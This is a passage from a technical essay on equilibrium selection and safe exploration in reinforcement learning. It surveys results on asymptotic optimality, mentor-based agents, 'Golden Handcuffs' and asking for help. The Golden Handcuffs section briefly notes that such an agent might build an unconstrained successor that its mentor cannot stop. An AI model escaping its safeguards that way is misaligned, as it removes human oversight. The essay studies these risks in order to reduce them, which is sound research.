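This account lets us derive the trembles instead of choosing them arbitrarily, but only if the players face comparable learning problems. They must be equally patient and start with the same beliefs about third parties. Each action must also reveal everything that matters to its own payoff and nothing about the payoffs of other actions. For example, a player who could read the critic's review at home would have less reason to experiment. In an earlier version of the paper, Fudenberg and He show that every perfect equilibrium of a two-player game is player-compatible, so choosing between two such equilibria takes a different argument.

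### Which equilibrium persistent noise selects

In a stag hunt, two hunters each choose between hunting a stag, which takes both of them, and a hare, which each can catch alone:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Hare | 3, 1 | 3, 3 |

"Both hunt stag" and "both hunt hare" are strict equilibria, so both are trembling-hand perfect, but they withstand different amounts of noise. If the other player hunts stag with probability s, hunting stag earns 1 + 3s and hunting hare earns 3, so stag is better only if s is above 2/3. The stag equilibrium can therefore withstand slips with probability up to 1/3, and the hare equilibrium up to 2/3. The hare equilibrium is risk-dominant, which in a two-by-two game means that the product of the two players' losses from deviating alone is larger than at the other equilibrium. Here the product is (3 − 1)² = 4 for hare and (4 − 3)² = 1 for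 stag.

Stochastic stability asks how much time players spend at each equilibrium if they keep making mistakes. An outcome is stochastically stable if its long-run share of time stays above zero as the noise vanishes. Garrido-Merchán calculates these shares for log-linear learning, in which one player at a time reconsiders and picks an action by softmax. Let β be 1 divided by the temperature, so a higher β means less noise:

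| β | Both hunt stag | Both hunt hare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25.9% | 42.7% |
| 2 | 11.5% | 85.3% |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 99.995% |

This happens because the mistake needed to leave the stag equilibrium lowers a player's payoff by 1, compared with 2 for the hare equilibrium. When β is large, these mistakes have probabilities of about e^(−β) and e^(−2β), so the players leave the stag equilibrium about e^β times as often as the hare equilibrium. As β grows, they spend almost all their time hunting hare, although both would earn more by hunting stag.

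Garrido-Merchán concludes that more data or a larger network wouldn't help cooperative learners avoid this. That is right in the long run, but the switch may take a very long time. At β = 10, two stag hunters need about 44,000 revisions on average before they switch to hare. (About half of all mistakes lead to a switch, because the other player may revise before the mistake is corrected and follow.) At β = 20, they need about 970 million. A system that starts with both players hunting stag could easily still be doing so at the end of its useful life.

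The order of limits matters here too. If the players learn forever at each noise level before reducing it, they end up hunting hare. If the noise shrinks as they learn, the outcome depends on how fast it shrinks. Suppose β grows as 0.75 ln t after t revisions. The probability of a mistake is then about t^(−0.75) at the stag equilibrium and t^(−1.5) at the hare equilibrium. Summed over t, the first is infinite and the second is finite, so the players eventually leave the stag equilibrium for good. If β instead grows as 2 ln t, both sums are finite, and the players may hunt stag forever. Both equilibria are trembling-hand perfect, so all these results are compatible with perfection.

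### Players who expect mistakes

Players can also take mistakes into account before seeing any. Kah and Walzl (2015), in *Stochastic stability in a learning dynamic with best response to noisy play*, study players who proceed as follows in each round:

1. Look at a random sample of recent rounds, and note how often the other players took each action.
2. Mix these frequencies with a little noise, for instance by assuming that with probability ε another player picks an action at random.
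3. Play a best response to the result.

In the shared-payoff game, an ordinary best-response learner who has seen only c is indifferent between a and b. With step 2, she always prefers b, so the players reach (b, c) at once. Like a single learner who plans for slips, she doesn't need to wait for them to happen.

Kah and Walzl prove that such players never use weakly dominated actions in the long run. Suppose also that the players remember enough rounds and draw large enough samples, and that the game is not one of certain degenerate cases. Then, for small enough ε, every set of outcomes in which play can get trapped includes all the actions used in some perfect equilibrium. If the game has only one perfect equilibrium and it doesn't involve randomizing, play eventually reaches that equilibrium and stays there.

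The general result is weaker than it may sound. The players can also keep using actions that belong to no equilibrium, and with very small samples they can cycle forever through such actions even when the game has a strict equilibrium. Some perfect equilibria are also out of reach, because the players expect a particular pattern of mistakes:

| | l | r | m₁ | m₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 5, 2 | 6, 4 | 3, 0 | 0, 3 |
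| D | 5, 4 | 6, −10 | 0, 3 | 2, −1 |

Both (D, l) and (U, r) are perfect. The row player's actions tie against l and r, so her choice depends on how likely she thinks m₁ and m₂ are. U is better by 3 against m₁, and D is better by 2 against m₂. If she thinks the two slips are equally likely, she prefers U, and only (U, r) lasts. If she thinks m₂ is twice as likely as m₁, she prefers D, and only (D, l) lasts. Except where a player has two actions with identical payoffs, any perfect equilibrium without randomization is a resting point for some pattern of expected mistakes. Learning therefore doesn't remove the need to choose which mistakes to consider.

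Expecting mistakes can also change which equilibrium is stochastically stable:

| | l | r | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 10, 10 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| D | 0, 0 | 4, 4 | 3, 0 |
| M | 10, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 2 |

Ordinary best-response learners leave (U, l) even when nobody makes a mistake. U and M tie against l, so the row player may drift to M. The column player's best response to M is m, the row player's best response to m is D, and the column player's best response to D is r. They then stay at (D, r), earning 4 each instead of 10. A row player who expects occasional mistakes strictly prefers U to M, and so does not drift to M. With large enough samples, (U, l) becomes the only stochastically stable outcome. Here, unlike in the stag hunt, allowing for noise leads to the better equilibrium.

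### Learning rules that favor strict equilibria

Many modern algorithms belong to a family called follow the regularized leader. Each player adds up what each action would have earned so far, then chooses the action probabilities that maximize the expected total minus a penalty. The penalty usually discourages putting nearly all the probability on one action. With an entropy penalty, this is the exponential weights algorithm, which makes an action's probability proportional to the exponential of its total.

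These players may not reach the perfect equilibrium of the shared-payoff game. Suppose each player sees what both of their actions would have earned on average and learns in very small steps. The probabilities of b and c then grow at the same proportional rate, so their ratio stays constant. If b starts at probability 0.5 and c at 0.2, the ratio is 2.5, so the probability of c approaches 0.4 as the probability of b approaches 1. The column player therefore keeps choosing the dominated action d 60% of the time, because she can learn to avoid d only while the row player still plays a.

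A general theorem explains why such learners have no particular tendency to converge to (b, c). In *The Equivalence of Dynamic and Strategic Stability under Regularized Learning in Games*, Boone and Mertikopoulos consider sets containing some of each player's actions. Such a set is closed under better replies if a player who switches from inside it to outside it always lowers their own payoff. For exponential weights and similar rules, they prove that a set has this property exactly when it is stable and attracting, meaning that players who start near it probably stay near it and converge to it. With exponential weights, the convergence is geometric.

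A single combination of actions is closed under better replies only if it is a strict equilibrium. Both equilibria of the stag hunt are strict, so each attracts players who start near it, and which one they reach can depend on where they start. In the shared-payoff game, (b, c) isn't strict, because the row player can switch to a without lowering their payoff. The only closed set there is the whole game, so the theorem yields no prediction.

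The standard guarantee for these algorithms, no regret, is weaker still. It means that a player does at least as well on average as any single action would have done against the same opponents. Boone and Mertikopoulos discuss a four-action game in which players can use strictly dominated actions forever and still have no regret. A shared coin flip determines whether both players use B or both use D, and each earns 2/3. Action A always earns 1/3 more than B, and C always earns 1/3 more than D. But a player who always chose A or always chose C would be mismatched half the time and earn only 1/2, so neither player has regret. Regularized learners can't keep up this pattern, because they have no common coin, and a minimal set closed under better replies contains no dominated actions.

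Strictness also matters when players choose from a continuum. In *Robust Equilibria in Continuous Games*, Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025) ask which equilibria survive every small change to the payoffs. No equilibrium does if "small" means only that each payoff changes by a small amount. Suppose a player earns −x for choosing x between 0 and 1, so her best choice is 0. Adding 0.001 · sin(2000x) changes no payoff by more than 0.001, but payoffs now rise as x increases from 0, so 0 is no longer her best choice.

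They therefore require the slopes of the payoffs to change little as well. An equilibrium then survives exactly when each player's payoff falls at a positive rate in every direction she can move. For example, 0 is robust if the payoff is −x, but not if it is −x², because the slope at 0 is then zero and adding 0.001x moves the best choice to 0.0005. When players randomize over finitely many actions, an equilibrium meets this condition exactly when it is strict. The equilibrium (b, c) fails because an extra 0.001 for (a, c) would make the row player switch. Surviving mistakes in the actions is therefore different from surviving mistakes in the payoffs.

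If players start close enough to a robust equilibrium and learn in small enough constant steps, they converge to it with high probability, even if their information about the slopes is noisy. This holds for every choice of penalty. But persistent noise prevents convergence to any equilibrium in the interior, such as choosing heads or tails with equal probability in matching pennies.

Between these cases, whether the player converges can depend on the penalty. Lotidis and colleagues give an example in which a single player earns −(3/4)x^(4/3), so her best choice is 0, where the slope vanishes. She almost surely converges to 0 with a penalty of −2√x, but almost surely doesn't with an entropy penalty. Her running total behaves like a random walk with a pull towards the optimum that weakens as she approaches it. With the entropy penalty, the pull fades exponentially with the size of the total,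 so noise keeps carrying her back, whereas with −2√x it fades slowly enough to overcome the noise.

### Computing a perfect equilibrium directly

If the payoffs are known, one can compute a perfect equilibrium without relying on players to learn it. *Using Simulated Annealing to Calculate the Trembles of Trembling Hand Perfection* searches at random for equilibria of perturbed games and produces a sequence of fully mixed strategies that eventually converges to a perfect equilibrium. The user can't determine when to stop the search from eventual convergence alone.

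Two-player zero-sum games allow more systematic methods, but simple ones can still diverge. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, one player chooses x and earns xy, while the other chooses y and earns −xy. The equilibrium is at x = y = 0. Suppose both start at 1 and repeatedly change their choices by 0.1 times the slope of their payoffs. After 200 steps, their distance from the equilibrium grows from 1.41 to 3.83. If each player instead takes a trial step, then uses the slope found there to step from the original point, the distance falls to 0.52.

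*Last-iterate Convergence to Trembling-hand Perfect Equilibria* (2022) combines steps of this kind with shrinking trembles. In each phase, its algorithm fixes the minimum probabilities and the strength of a regularization penalty, then repeatedly updates both players' strategies, using an intermediate step in each update. Later phases have smaller trembles and last longer. The current strategies converge to a perfect equilibrium with trembles at single moves, so averaging over past play is unnecessary.

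This takes a lot of computation. If, for example, each phase halves the tremble probability and doubles the number of steps, then after ten halvings a phase is 1,024 times as long as the first. The updates also use the full payoff matrix, so the method solves a known game rather than learning an unknown one. Very small tremble probabilities also cause numerical problems. If each tremble has probability one in a million, a position that takes three trembles to reach has probability 10⁻¹⁸, and a bad plan there changes the total payoff by less than the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic.

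Stopping at a fixed ε takes less computation and still limits the loss. Suppose payoffs in a zero-sum game with simultaneous moves differ by at most R, and a player uses her equilibrium strategy for the game with uniform trembles of size ε. Against an opponent who never slips, she gets within εR/(1 − ε) of the original game's value. With R = 10 and ε = 0.001, she loses at most about 0.01. In a game with many moves, though, she can lose little overall and still play very badly in positions she rarely reaches, which trembling-hand perfection is meant to exclude.

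## Which unsafe exploration does a convergence requirement rule out?

Requiring a learner to converge to a particular policy, such as a robust optimum, rules out very little unsafe exploration. The learner can't keep taking a dangerous action at a fixed rate forever, but it can take the action any number of times, as long as it does so more and more rarely. If the learner also has to succeed in every environment it can't exclude in advance, it has to run dangerous experiments. Criteria that add up losses from the start are stricter, but when one mistake can be permanent, a learner needs prior knowledge or help to satisfy them.

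### A trap one wrong step away

Suppose a learner has a safe action that gives a reward of 1 per step, and another action that it has never tried. The untried action is fatal, but the learner doesn't know this. At each step t, starting at t = 2, it tries the action with probability 1/t. Its probability of surviving to step T is

(1 − 1/2) × (1 − 1/3) × … × (1 − 1/T) = 1/2 × 2/3 × … × (T − 1)/T = 1/T

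Its chance of surviving 1,000 steps is therefore 0.1%, and in the long run it is certain to die. But its policy converges to always taking the safe action, which is the best policy and the robust optimum.

If the learner explores with probability 1/t² instead, it survives to step T with probability

(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × … × (1 − 1/T²) = (T + 1)/(2T)

which approaches 1/2. The learner survives half the time only because half the time it never experiments. If the untried action were harmless and gave a reward of 2, the same learner would try it about 0.64 times on average over its whole life. Half of all such learners would never try it and would settle for a reward of 1 forever.

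Other schedules have the same problem. As with SARSA, the learner keeps exploring forever only if the exploration probabilities add up to infinity. If they do, and each step's exploration is independent, the learner is certain to take the fatal action eventually.

If the action is less deadly, the learner still dies eventually, but it can survive much longer. If the action kills with probability 0.01, a learner that explores with probability 1/t at step t survives a million steps with probability 0.87 and 10¹⁰⁰ steps with probability 0.10.

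### Optimal from wherever the learner is

Most general convergence requirements concern how well a learner does from its current position onward. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two of them. Let h be the history of everything that has happened so far. Let V*(h) be the highest expected discounted reward that any policy can earn from there, and let V(h) be the expected discounted reward of the learner's own policy. Both are on a scale from 0 to 1.

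- A learner is strongly asymptotically optimal if V*(h) − V(h) goes to zero in every environment in a given class.
- It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this difference over all steps so far goes to zero in every such environment.

Suppose one lever pays out two-thirds of the time and another one-third. A learner that always pulls the better lever except at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on is weakly but not strongly optimal, because its value drops by the same amount just before each bad pull. If it instead pulls the worse lever with probability 1/t at step t, it is strongly optimal, because its expected loss shrinks to zero.

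The history h includes the learner's past mistakes. A learner that has entered an inescapable hell therefore counts as optimal, since no policy could do better from there. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this and regard it as unavoidable when learning in environments where some mistakes are permanent.

Even so, the criteria are hard to meet. For the class of all deterministic environments that a computer could simulate, Lattimore and Hutter prove that

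- no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if the discount function is computable;
- no computable policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal, because an environment can simulate the policy and reward only the actions that it doesn't take;
- some uncomputable policy is weakly asymptotically optimal with ordinary geometric discounting;
- no policy at all is weakly asymptotically optimal if step k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)). The learner then looks further ahead as it ages, and thorough exploration would take up a fixed share of its life.

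The proof for strong optimality uses an environment where "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. A strongly optimal policy must eventually stop playing long runs of "down". A second environment is identical until the learner plays such a run, after which "down" gives a reward of 1 forever, so the policy never receives the higher reward.

A learner can get around this obstacle by randomizing, which these policies never do. If it plays "down" with probability 1/ln t at step t, its expected loss goes to zero, but runs of "down" of any fixed length still occur infinitely often. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes an earlier randomizing agent, Inq, which explores more when it expects to learn more and is strongly asymptotically optimal with geometric discounting. Exploring on a fixed schedule isn't enough,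 because some opportunities may be too rare. If one arises only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, a learner that explores with probability 1/t at step t tries it only once on average in its whole life.

### Curiosity and the cat

Cohen and colleagues prove that asymptotic optimality is dangerous in itself. Their theorem covers any learner that is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class that includes every environment with computable probabilities. Its one assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven, is that the learner's value eventually stays below the maximum of 1 by some fixed margin. Under these conditions, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

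An event is accessible infinitely often if recognizable opportunities to cause it keep recurring and following some fixed computable plan at each opportunity would cause it with at least some fixed probability. Otherwise it becomes inaccessible. If the event is the learner's own destruction, the learner ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call a learner that is unable to destroy itself incapacitated, because almost any capable agent in the real world has the means to do so. They give the example of psychiatric hospitals, which have to worry about patients' pens.

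For a plan of one step, the proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose the learner keeps getting opportunities to try the plan but tries it only finitely often, say five times.
2. Imagine a second environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the sixth try, after which it gives the maximum reward forever.
3. The learner never makes a sixth try, so it has the same experiences in both environments and behaves the same way.
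4. In the second environment, the best policy is worth 1 at every opportunity, but the learner's value stays clearly below 1 by the No Heaven assumption. The learner is therefore not asymptotically optimal there.
5. So an asymptotically optimal learner must try the plan infinitely often.

The proof extends to longer plans by adding one step at a time. If each try has at least a 1% chance of destroying the learner, its chance of surviving 1,000 tries is at most about 0.004%, and it survives infinitely many tries with probability zero.

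The No Heaven assumption matters because a learner that already gets the maximum reward has nothing to gain from exploring. A similar theorem holds for weakly asymptotically optimal learners, but only for opportunities that make up a positive share of all steps. Neither theorem gives a timescale, so, as with the action that kills once in a hundred tries, a learner that is doomed in the limit could still last longer than its designers need it to.

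### Knowing better than to try

One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, but it bothered him that he might be missing out on something enormous. The story also suggests an objection to the theorem, which assumes a learner that can't rule out any computable environment, including one where the laws of physics change tomorrow. A sensible person knows enough physics to rule out flying this way.

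Defenders of the theorem reply that more ordinary uncertainty presents the same choice. Nobody knows everything an untested technology will do, so a civilization must either do without the knowledge or accept some risk of ruin. The objection does hold for many everyday experiments. Someone trying a new dish doesn't know whether she will like it, but has good reason to believe it won't poison her. A learner with a good model can likewise explore only where it is unsure about the reward but confident that any damage won't last. It then gives up asymptotic optimality, because it never tries some plans.

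People also disagree about how many traps the real world contains. Early experimenters with electricity knew too little physics to rule out a catastrophe, and none occurred. But nobody could safely learn about nuclear war by trial and error.

An alternative is a Bayes-optimal agent, which assigns a prior probability to each possible environment, updates on what it sees, and maximizes expected reward. It experiments only when it expects to gain more reward than it gives up. The best-known example, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI, considers all computable environments and is not asymptotically optimal.

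Cohen and colleagues show how such an agent can stop exploring. Action 0 always pays 1/2. Action 1 pays 0 until some unknown step i and 1 from then on, or else pays 0 forever. The agent gives "forever" a prior probability of 1/2 and each step i a probability of 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)), starting from i = 0. Its discount factor is 0.9. Trying action 1 at the start is worth at least

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

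compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability of "forever" rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most

(102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455

so the agent sticks to action 0. If action 1 starts paying at step 150, the agent never finds out.

Whether this caution is wise depends on the prior. Suppose a familiar action gives a reward of 0.5 per step, and the agent believes that pulling an untried lever will give 1 per step forever with probability q and 0 per step forever otherwise. A Bayes-optimal agent pulls the lever if q is above 0.5. An agent with q = 0.6 will therefore get 0 forever if the lever is a trap, while an agent with q = 0.4 will never pull the lever and so never correct its belief if the lever is good. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) points out that AIXI's prior can steer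 it away from traps or into them. Bayes-optimality therefore rules out unsafe exploration only to the extent that the prior already identifies what is unsafe.

### The brick

Harm that the learner survives also disappears in the limit. Suppose a brick falls in round 2. A learner that steps aside loses nothing, while one that stays put loses 1,000. Both act perfectly from round 3 on. The learner that stays put still converges to the best policy and is strongly asymptotically optimal. Its average loss over T rounds is 1,000/T, which goes to zero as T grows. Its discounted loss, scaled to a per-step reward, is 1,000γ(1 − γ), which goes to zero as the discount factor γ approaches 1.

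More bricks don't necessarily change this. If a brick hits the learner in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, it is hit six times in the first million rounds and loses 0.006 per round on average. The average still goes to zero, although the total loss has no upper limit.

A designer might prefer a guarantee that covers the learner's whole life. *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* argues that such a guarantee can't be certain, because cosmic rays have a tiny but positive probability of flipping any set of bits in a computer's memory, including those that would cause a well-designed system to do something terrible. A realistic lifetime guarantee therefore has to bound the probability of disaster.

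### Counting losses from the start

Regret compares the learner with the best policy followed from the first step, so it counts permanent damage. A learner that enters hell on its first step loses the full reward at every later step, so its average regret never shrinks.

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* defines a class of environments as learnable if there is a family of policies, one for each discount factor γ, whose regret in every environment of the class goes to zero as γ approaches 1. Regret here is on the scale of a reward per step. A learner with γ closer to 1 has more time to explore before its losses matter, and it can also use a more careful policy. Asymptotic optimality instead fixes γ and lets time go to infinity, so it disregards nearly everything that happens in the period that had most of the weight under the learner's original discounting.

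Requiring learnability rules out entering hell, but in some classes of environments no learner can meet the requirement. Suppose one of two buttons leads to heaven, with a reward of 1 forever, and the other to hell, with a reward of 0 forever. The learner must press one immediately, without any information about which is which. If it presses the left button with probability p, its regret is 1 − p when heaven is on the left and p when heaven is on the right. For any p, one of these is at least 1/2, so the class containing both environments is not learnable.

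Traps make a class unlearnable only when the learner can't identify them without entering them. If the learner could instead spend one step reading a sign that labels the buttons, it would lose at most 1 − γ, which goes to zero as γ goes to 1.

Regret also depends on whether the learner is unsure which environment it is in or the environment itself is random. If a fair coin inside the environment decides which button leads to heaven, there is only one environment, and its best policy earns 1/2 on average. Pressing either button then has zero regret, although the learner faces the same danger.

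If every environment in a class has finitely many states and the learner can always get from any state to any other, the class is learnable even when the learner can't see the state directly. Any Bayes-optimal agent then succeeds too, if the class is countable and the agent's prior gives every environment a positive probability. Most of learning theory similarly assumes that every mistake is recoverable. A learner designed under that assumption has no protection against traps.

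### Safe exploration in the limit

*Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2018) keeps the convergence requirement but limits which actions remain in the final policy. It proposes that a learner keep some randomness forever, because an adversary can exploit completely predictable behavior. A self-driving car that always takes the fastest route, for example, is easy to ambush. But an ε-greedy learner near a cliff will keep falling off if it never stops exploring.

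Their solution adapts the rank-based exploration that Singh and colleagues studied. On a grid where the learner can stay put or move in four directions, and at most one move leads over the cliff, the probability of the lowest-ranked action goes to zero while the other four keep positive probabilities. This requires designers to know how many actions might be unsafe. A variant that reduces an action's probability according to its estimated value doesn't require this, but the probability of an unsafe action never reaches zero. If that probability is one in a million per step, the learner has a 63% chance of falling at least once in its first million steps.

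Even requiring the probability of exploring to go to zero rules out little unsafe exploration. The convergence theorem, like the one for SARSA, requires the learner to take even unsafe actions infinitely often, so it never stops falling altogether. Åslund and colleagues assume that the learner can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from every fall. Their method makes the final policy safer, but it doesn't prevent unsafe actions during learning.

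### Letting someone else go first

Other proposals give the learner an advisor or mentor who already avoids the traps. In Vanessa Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the learner either acts for itself or lets the advisor act. The discussion of *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* sets out the assumptions that the advisor never falls into a trap and always has at least a small probability of taking the best action. The learner acts for itself only when it is confident enough that the advisor might have taken the same action, and it requires more confidence as it becomes more patient. Under these assumptions, its regret goes to zero as the discount factor approaches 1.

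For example, suppose a learner can work for a reward of 1, idle for a reward of 0, or enter a trap. The advisor works 10% of the time and idles 90% of the time, so it earns only 0.1 per step. The learner can watch until it sees the advisor work, which takes 10 steps on average, and then work forever without needing to find out what the third action does. It therefore does much better than its advisor without exploring on its own.

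The basic result depends heavily on its assumptions that the advisor is perfectly safe and that there are finitely many states and hypotheses. An advisor that makes a fatal mistake once in 1,000 steps has about a 10% chance of making one during 100 steps of delegation. Kosoy has relaxed the safety assumption to allow a small probability of disaster.

Cohen and colleagues propose a similar agent, called Mentee, that works in any computable environment. Mentee lets a mentor act with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn from watching. Otherwise, it maximizes expected reward according to its current beliefs. They prove that the probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero, and that in the limit Mentee does at least as well as the mentor would. Because the prior has finite entropy, Mentee can gain only a finite amount of information, so it can't keep expecting to learn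 a lot from the mentor.

The test environment for Mentee was a 10-by-10 grid with reward dispensers and traps that gave a reward of −30 per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than the mentor and better than Inq and two other asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

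Mentee's guarantee has the same gap as asymptotic optimality, because it compares Mentee with a mentor who takes over from Mentee's current position. If Mentee has already ruined itself, the mentor could do no better from there. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only Mentee's exploration is safe. Mentee could still destroy itself by acting on mistaken beliefs about what is best.

### Golden handcuffs

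Ebtekar and Cohen address this gap with an agent that is pessimistic about anything new. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number. It acts as follows:

1. If the best achievable value according to its beliefs is −1 or lower, a mentor takes the next step.
2. With probability t^(−1/3) at step t, a randomly chosen mentor takes over for a while so that the agent can learn.
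3. Otherwise the agent maximizes expected reward.

After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from change and much to lose. Its prior always includes the possibility that an unprecedented event will bring a reward of −L forever. If this has probability q, the value is at most 1 − (L + 1)q, so a mentor takes over whenever q is at least 2/(L + 1). With L = 3,000, a probability of one in 1,000 is enough.

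The safety theorem uses the complexity K of an event, which is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes it. If L is at least 2^(K + C), where C is a constant, the agent never causes the event by its own choice before a mentor has done so. Unlike the limit theorems, this guarantee applies from the first step.

A separate performance theorem shows that, for any δ > 0, the expected number of the first T steps at which a mentor could do better by at least δ grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + δ). This comparison also starts from the agent's current position, so the safety theorem has to rule out early disasters.

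Protecting against an event whose description is 20 bits longer requires an L about a million times larger, and the bound on how often the agent defers for safety grows in proportion to L. The agent also defers in order to learn, and this becomes less frequent only slowly. With a discount factor of 0.99, the schedule in the theorem puts a mentor in control about 70% of the time around step one million, 26% around step one billion and 4% around step one trillion.

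The agent is also uncomputable, and it can't distinguish good novelty from bad. It may never achieve a success that no mentor could, even one that is simple to describe. Ebtekar and Cohen add that it might build a successor without handcuffs, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

### Asking for help

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the only objective is to avoid catastrophe. The payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of surviving all T steps. Regret is the mentor's probability of survival minus the learner's, and it must go to zero as T grows.

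This is much stricter than asking for a low average risk. Compare three learners whose mentor is perfectly safe:

| Risk of catastrophe at each step | Average risk | Probability of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1/t, from t = 2 | goes to 0 | goes to 0 |
| 1/t², from t = 2 | goes to 0 | goes to 1/2 |
| T^(−3/2), where T is the known number of steps | goes to 0 | goes to 1 |

Only the last learner meets the new criterion. Its total risk is at most 1/√T, or 1% over 10,000 steps.

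To reach this standard, the learner must know when to ask for advice. Plaut and colleagues assume that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one, with an error at most proportional to the distance between the two situations. The learner can then act alone in familiar situations and ask in unfamiliar ones.

This assumption isn't enough by itself. They prove that any learner whose share of steps spent asking for help goes to zero is nearly guaranteed to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even with a perfectly safe mentor. If the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes, the learner can succeed while the share of steps on which it asks for help goes to zero.

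A learner that only avoids catastrophe might achieve nothing else. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to ordinary rewards in environments with infinitely many states and irreversible actions. They compare the learner with a mentor who starts from the same state but follows a separate trajectory, so a learner that falls into a trap the mentor would have avoided keeps losing reward relative to the mentor. They prove that the learner's average regret still goes to zero, as does the share of steps on which it asks for help.

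Learning can take an extremely long time when situations differ in many ways. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on total regret over T steps grows roughly as T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)). Reducing the bound on average regret tenfold takes about 10,000 times as many steps when n is 1, and 10²² times as many when n is 10. Regret is also measured only against the mentor, whereas Kosoy's learner approaches the best policy under stronger assumptions.

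### Ending up beside a trap

A learner can avoid every disaster during training and still settle somewhere dangerous. For instance, at a fixed discount factor, the settler's robust optimum is the home beside the trap. Requiring low regret against the best policy rules out that home if slips occur at a fixed rate and the settler becomes patient enough. A learner that imitates a mentor may settle beside the trap if the mentor would.

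The table compares the criteria when nothing else constrains the learner.

| Requirement | One early disaster | Endless risky experiments | Final policy beside a trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence to a robust optimum, fixed discount factor | allows it | allows them if they become rarer | allows it for slightly more reward |
| Asymptotic optimality in all computable environments | allows it | requires them, unless rewards are already nearly perfect | allows it |
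| Bayes-optimality | depends on the prior | excludes them unless the expected benefit exceeds the cost | allows it if the expected reward is higher |
| Safe exploration in the limit | allows it | allows them if they become rarer | allows it, but not deliberate steps into the trap |
| Eventually matching a mentor from the current position | allows it | allows them if they become rarer | allows it if the reward is as high as the mentor's |
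| Average regret against the best policy goes to zero | excludes it if the damage is permanent and avoidable | excludes them if they are eventually fatal | excludes it if slips have a fixed rate and patience grows |
| Survival probability approaches the mentor's | excludes fatal disasters that the mentor would avoid | excludes them if their total risk stays above the mentor's | allows it if it is as safe as the mentor's policy |
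| Golden Handcuffs safety theorem | excludes simple events that no mentor has caused | excludes them until a mentor has caused the same event | allows it if a mentor has already gone there |
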